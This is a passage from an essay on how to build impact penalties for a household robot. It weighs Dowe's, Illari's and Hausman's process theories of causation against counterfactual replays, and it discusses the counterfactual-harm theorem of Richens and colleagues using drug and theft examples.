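Backup preventers require more computation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone bumps a billiard table, which keeps a ball out of the pocket, and then knocks the ball with an elbow. Without the bump, the elbow would still have kept the ball out, so condition 2 fails. Dowe therefore allows an alternative condition, that there is some other event $C$ such that, if neither $A$ nor $C$ had occurred, $x$ would have caused $B$. A program has to search for $C$. A further clause covers preventers that did not act but would have if needed. With ten possible preventers in a house, even testing them one at a time takes ten more simulations for each event.

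The definitions also cover far too many omissions. On Dowe's account, a person quasi-causes the death of penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark. The neighbour's plant is a milder case of the same kind. Dowe explains our different reactions to such cases partly by people's knowledge, intentions and duties, none of which appear in a record of physical exchanges.

In his reply, Dowe concedes that causation and quasi-causation play very similar roles in explanation, evidence and planning, and that the distinction matters only in metaphysics. On his account, even drowning someone by holding their head under water is quasi-causation, because it works by keeping oxygen out. A penalty that counts only genuine causation would therefore miss the drowning. An impact penalty is a practical tool, so even if Dowe's reply saves the theory, a designer has no reason to treat a drowning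 more leniently than a blow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes two objections Schaffer makes to the reply. One is that Dowe's theory describes causation only in the actual world, whereas quasi-causation depends on what would cause what in other possible worlds. On David Lewis's standard account, our conservation laws would probably fail in those worlds. A simulation has a similar fault if the engineer makes a full watering can appear beside the plant, because the energy and mass in the log no longer balance. This objection matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because the engineer can avoid most of the problem by changing the robot's command and letting its simulated motors do the rest.

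The other objection is harder to avoid. If quasi-causation plays the same role as causation in explanation and decisions, then the broader relation that includes both better deserves the name "causation". Whatever we call it, the penalty must be based on this broader relation, which includes a counterfactual.

### Information from something that didn't happen

Illari tries to fit causation by absence into a production account by changing what counts as a connection. Suppose Billy tells Suzy that they will meet for lunch at 2 p.m. unless he phones by noon. He doesn't phone, so Suzy knows to go. The physical process has a gap but the information does not, since a zero in a string of ones and zeros also carries information. Illari concludes that the problem of absences comes from an outdated idea of connection.

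Part of this is measurable. If Billy cancels one lunch in ten, his silence carries $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits and a call would carry $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.3$ bits. But the calculation depends on the probability of a call that never came and on the arrangement between Billy and Suzy, without which his silence would mean nothing. Both are facts about alternatives to what happened, so the number of bits measures dependence.

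Applying this proposal to the plants gives the result already in the table. The robot's choice carries 1 bit about each plant's survival, whatever the robot does. To improve on that, a designer would need to identify a particular piece of information that travels from the robot to the plant, as Collier's theory requires. Illari gives no procedure for doing this when nothing travels, and defers to theories of dependence on which absences are relevant. The proposal explains why people cite absences as causes, but it gives a designer no new quantity to record.

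### Chalk and relevance

The chalk case has the opposite fault, because a connection exists but doesn't matter. The robot's hand touches the white ball, the white ball hits the black ball, and the black ball drops. Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward both raised the general objection that we can know a process connects two events without knowing which of its features made a difference. Woodward writes that transmitting a conserved quantity "tells us nothing about which features of the process are causally or explanatorily relevant".

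Dowe's repair requires a thread of facts about conserved quantities, in which any change from one quantity to another happens at an interaction involving both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone electrically charges a steel ball as it rolls toward a collision with another ball. The charging changes the ball's charge and the collision changes its momentum, but no interaction links the two changes. No thread therefore connects them, and the charge correctly counts as irrelevant to the collision.

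This works because charge and momentum are already on the list of conserved quantities. Chalk isn't, so "the ball has a chalk mark" must first be restated in terms of a quantity that is. An obvious choice is to say that the ball gained a few milligrams of mass, and with it a little mass-energy. But the collision also changes the ball's energy, so the thread then runs from the chalk to the black ball, and the repair fails in the case that prompted it.

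Coincidences also cause trouble. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a billiard ball happens to give off an alpha particle just as it hits another ball. Dowe's rule that a single law must govern the changes separates the emission from the collision only if they involve different quantities. In a simulator, everything within one time step happens at the same instant, so such coincidences would be common.

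Hausman (2002), in *Physical causation*, finds a deeper problem. Hitting a tennis ball against a wall doesn't cause the wall to remain standing, although the ball and the wall exchange momentum. Dowe excludes this connection by requiring an effect to be a specific physical fact, such as an object having a particular momentum. "The wall is still standing" doesn't qualify because it is true at every momentum below the level at which the wall would collapse.

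Dowe has a good reason for this rule. If someone heats a cold room for an hour and the room has cooled to 2 °C an hour later, a thread of energy leads from the heater to that temperature. Without the rule, the theory would count turning on the heater as a cause of the room being unbearably cold.

But the rule also excludes most of the effects a designer cares about. By Hausman's reasoning, neither water nor fertilizer can cause a plant to survive, because survival covers countless physical states. "Broken" and "in the pocket" also cover countless states, so a penalty that followed the rule could count a fragment's exact momentum against the robot but not the breaking of the vase. Dowe also allows everyday facts to be effects when they depend on specific physical facts, but Hausman thinks this contradicts the rule.

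Hausman suggests accepting that the ball and the standing wall are causally connected, and explaining separately why nobody would call one a cause of the other. A designer can do this by replaying the shot without the chalk. If the black ball still drops, the chalk was irrelevant. This test is easy to run in a simulator, but it is counterfactual.

### A theorem about factual measures

The results so far come from particular cases, and a better trace might handle them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, prove a general limit. They define the harm of an action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$ by comparing it with a default action $\bar a$:

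$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\big).$$

$U$ measures how good a result is for the person affected, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have had in the same case. The agent maximizes $U - \lambda h$, which has the same form as a reward with an impact penalty. In a model of an antipsychotic drug, taken from a meta-analysis of clinical trials, a dose with 2% less expected benefit than the most effective dose had 90% less expected harm.

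Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, while 10% of all patients given treatment 2 die although they would have recovered untreated. From the recovery rates alone, one can conclude only that each treatment harms at most 20% of patients in this way.

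The theorem concerns factual objectives, which are expected values of a fixed function $J(a, x, y)$ of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For every such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes it favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another is at least as good on average and does less harm. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help if the objective stays the same.

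An example with two new drugs shows how the proof works. Each drug cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, and half of all patients would recover untreated. Half of the patients drug B kills would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 10%. Drug A's harm is 20% in a possible world where all the patients it kills would have recovered untreated, and zero in one where they would all have died anyway. Every recorded frequency is the same in both worlds, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both, and in one of them it allows the agent to choose the more harmful drug.

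The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.
- The action alone doesn't settle how good the result is. Among the default and two other actions, the best result of any one must beat the worst result of any other.
- Harm means being worse off than under the default action.
- The objective stays fixed when the environment changes.

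The proof also restricts the agent to two options, neither of which is the default action. The restriction is necessary because an objective that rewarded only the default action would never be harmful by this definition. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover a penalty so strong that the robot never moves.

The theorem applies to process traces because Richens and colleagues count every variable that the action can influence as part of the outcome $y$. A log of contacts, joules or labels records such variables, so it is part of $y$, and a penalty computed from it is another function $J(a, x, y)$. In the two-drug example, the log would record the same allergic reactions in both worlds.

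Traces are still useful because a medical record that distinguishes allergic reactions from the disease would separate treatment 1 from treatment 2, which recovery rates can't do. But this only works while the processes keep their usual meaning. If a drug instead switched off the immune response that would have saved the patient, the record would show the disease killing the patient. This is Schaffer's problem again, and the theorem allows this kind of change in mechanism.

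The theorem doesn't apply if a simulator uses the trace to reconstruct the hidden factors and reruns the case, but then the objective is no longer factual. A production theorist can also reject the theorem's counterfactual definition of harm and argue that drug A killed 20% of its patients in both worlds, whatever would have happened to them otherwise, and that the trace records this correctly. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed penalty on a trace can reliably prevent harm in the counterfactual sense, but not that traces fail to measure production.

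### Combining a trace with a replay

Some philosophers have concluded that causation needs both counterfactual influence and physical connection. Schaffer, in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that counterfactual influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and that physical connection is the missing part. *Causation by Disconnection* argues that physical connection alone isn't enough either.

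The most natural way to combine the two measures is to use the trace to select changes and the replay to measure their size. The robot is penalized only for changes in labelled objects, and only by the amount that disappears when the simulator replays the episode without the action. In the shop with the unpaid invoices, the penalty then counts the 250 extra reminders. A more cautious designer could use the larger of the two scores, so that either measure alone is enough for a penalty.

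A third option changes the replay itself. Richens and colleagues propose it for a case much like the backup, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have done so. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve had still behaved as she actually did, which was to steal nothing. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. For the robot, let $D$ be the damage, $a$ its actual action, $\bar a$ the default, and $o$ the recorded actions of everyone else. The penalty is

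$$\max\big(0,\; D(a, o) - D(\bar a, o)\big).$$

The log supplies $o$, so the simulator doesn't have to predict how people would have reacted.

The robot's default can be to carry out its assigned duties and otherwise do nothing. Richens and colleagues point out that Alice doesn't harm Bob by failing to give him golf clubs as a present, but she does harm him if she works in a shop and doesn't hand over clubs he has already paid for.

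The next table applies the combinations to the household cases.

| Case | Trace selects, replay sizes | Larger of the two | Replay with others held fixed and duties as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Wrong: the replay finds no difference | Right | Right: the second robot stays still |
| Assigned plant | Wrong: no label | Wrong: neither finds anything | Right: the default is to water it |
| Neighbour's plant | Right | Right | Right: the default is to leave it |
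| Removed guard | Wrong: no label | Right | Right: the rail holds the vase |
| Trigger | Right | Right | Right: the hatch stays open |
| Chalk | Right: the replay finds no difference | Wrong: the label alone is enough | Right: the player's shot is the same |
| Correct | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Using the trace to select changes does worse here than the plain replay. It removes the false penalty for the chalk, but it penalizes a loss only if both measures detect it, so it misses any loss that either one misses. It is the weakest of the three combinations for preventing damage, but it makes sense where false penalties are the main worry, as in a system whose labels spread too far.

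The perfect score in the last column calls for caution, because each change to the replay fixes a row that the plain replay got wrong. Repeating the second robot's recorded actions corrects the backup case, and the list of duties corrects the plant case. The modified replay still fails in other cases. If the robot asks a visitor to drop a vase and the visitor does, the replay repeats the visitor's recorded actions, so the vase breaks there too and the penalty is zero. The plain replay gets this case right because it lets the visitor react to the absence of the request.

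Holding people's actions fixed can also produce unrealistic replays. If the robot opened a door and someone walked through it, the door stays closed in the replay and the person walks into it.

The designer therefore has to decide whose reactions to hold fixed, and the trace doesn't show which ones. The visitor dropped the vase because of the robot's request, and the second robot stopped because the first had already emptied the shelf. A label would reach both the visitor and the second robot, but the replay has to keep the second robot stopped and let the visitor react.

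A program could instead try every way of holding other events fixed and penalize the agent if any of them reveals a loss. Richens and colleagues criticize a rival definition of harm that works roughly like this. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The soldier dies either way, but a rescue would succeed if the program held fixed that the second sniper doesn't shoot, so under that definition the officer harmed the soldier. Trying every combination also quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

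Two more of their cases suggest that a designer cannot make the choice by formula. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing \$2. In the other, Alice kills a captive painlessly before Eve can torture him to death. The two cases have identical causal diagrams and equations apart from the names of the variables. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, and many would deny that she harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed for the theft but let it vary for the killing, because Alice killed the captive to prevent the torture. A measure computed only from the diagram and equations must treat the two cases alike, so a designer who wants different penalties must also supply the reason for the action.
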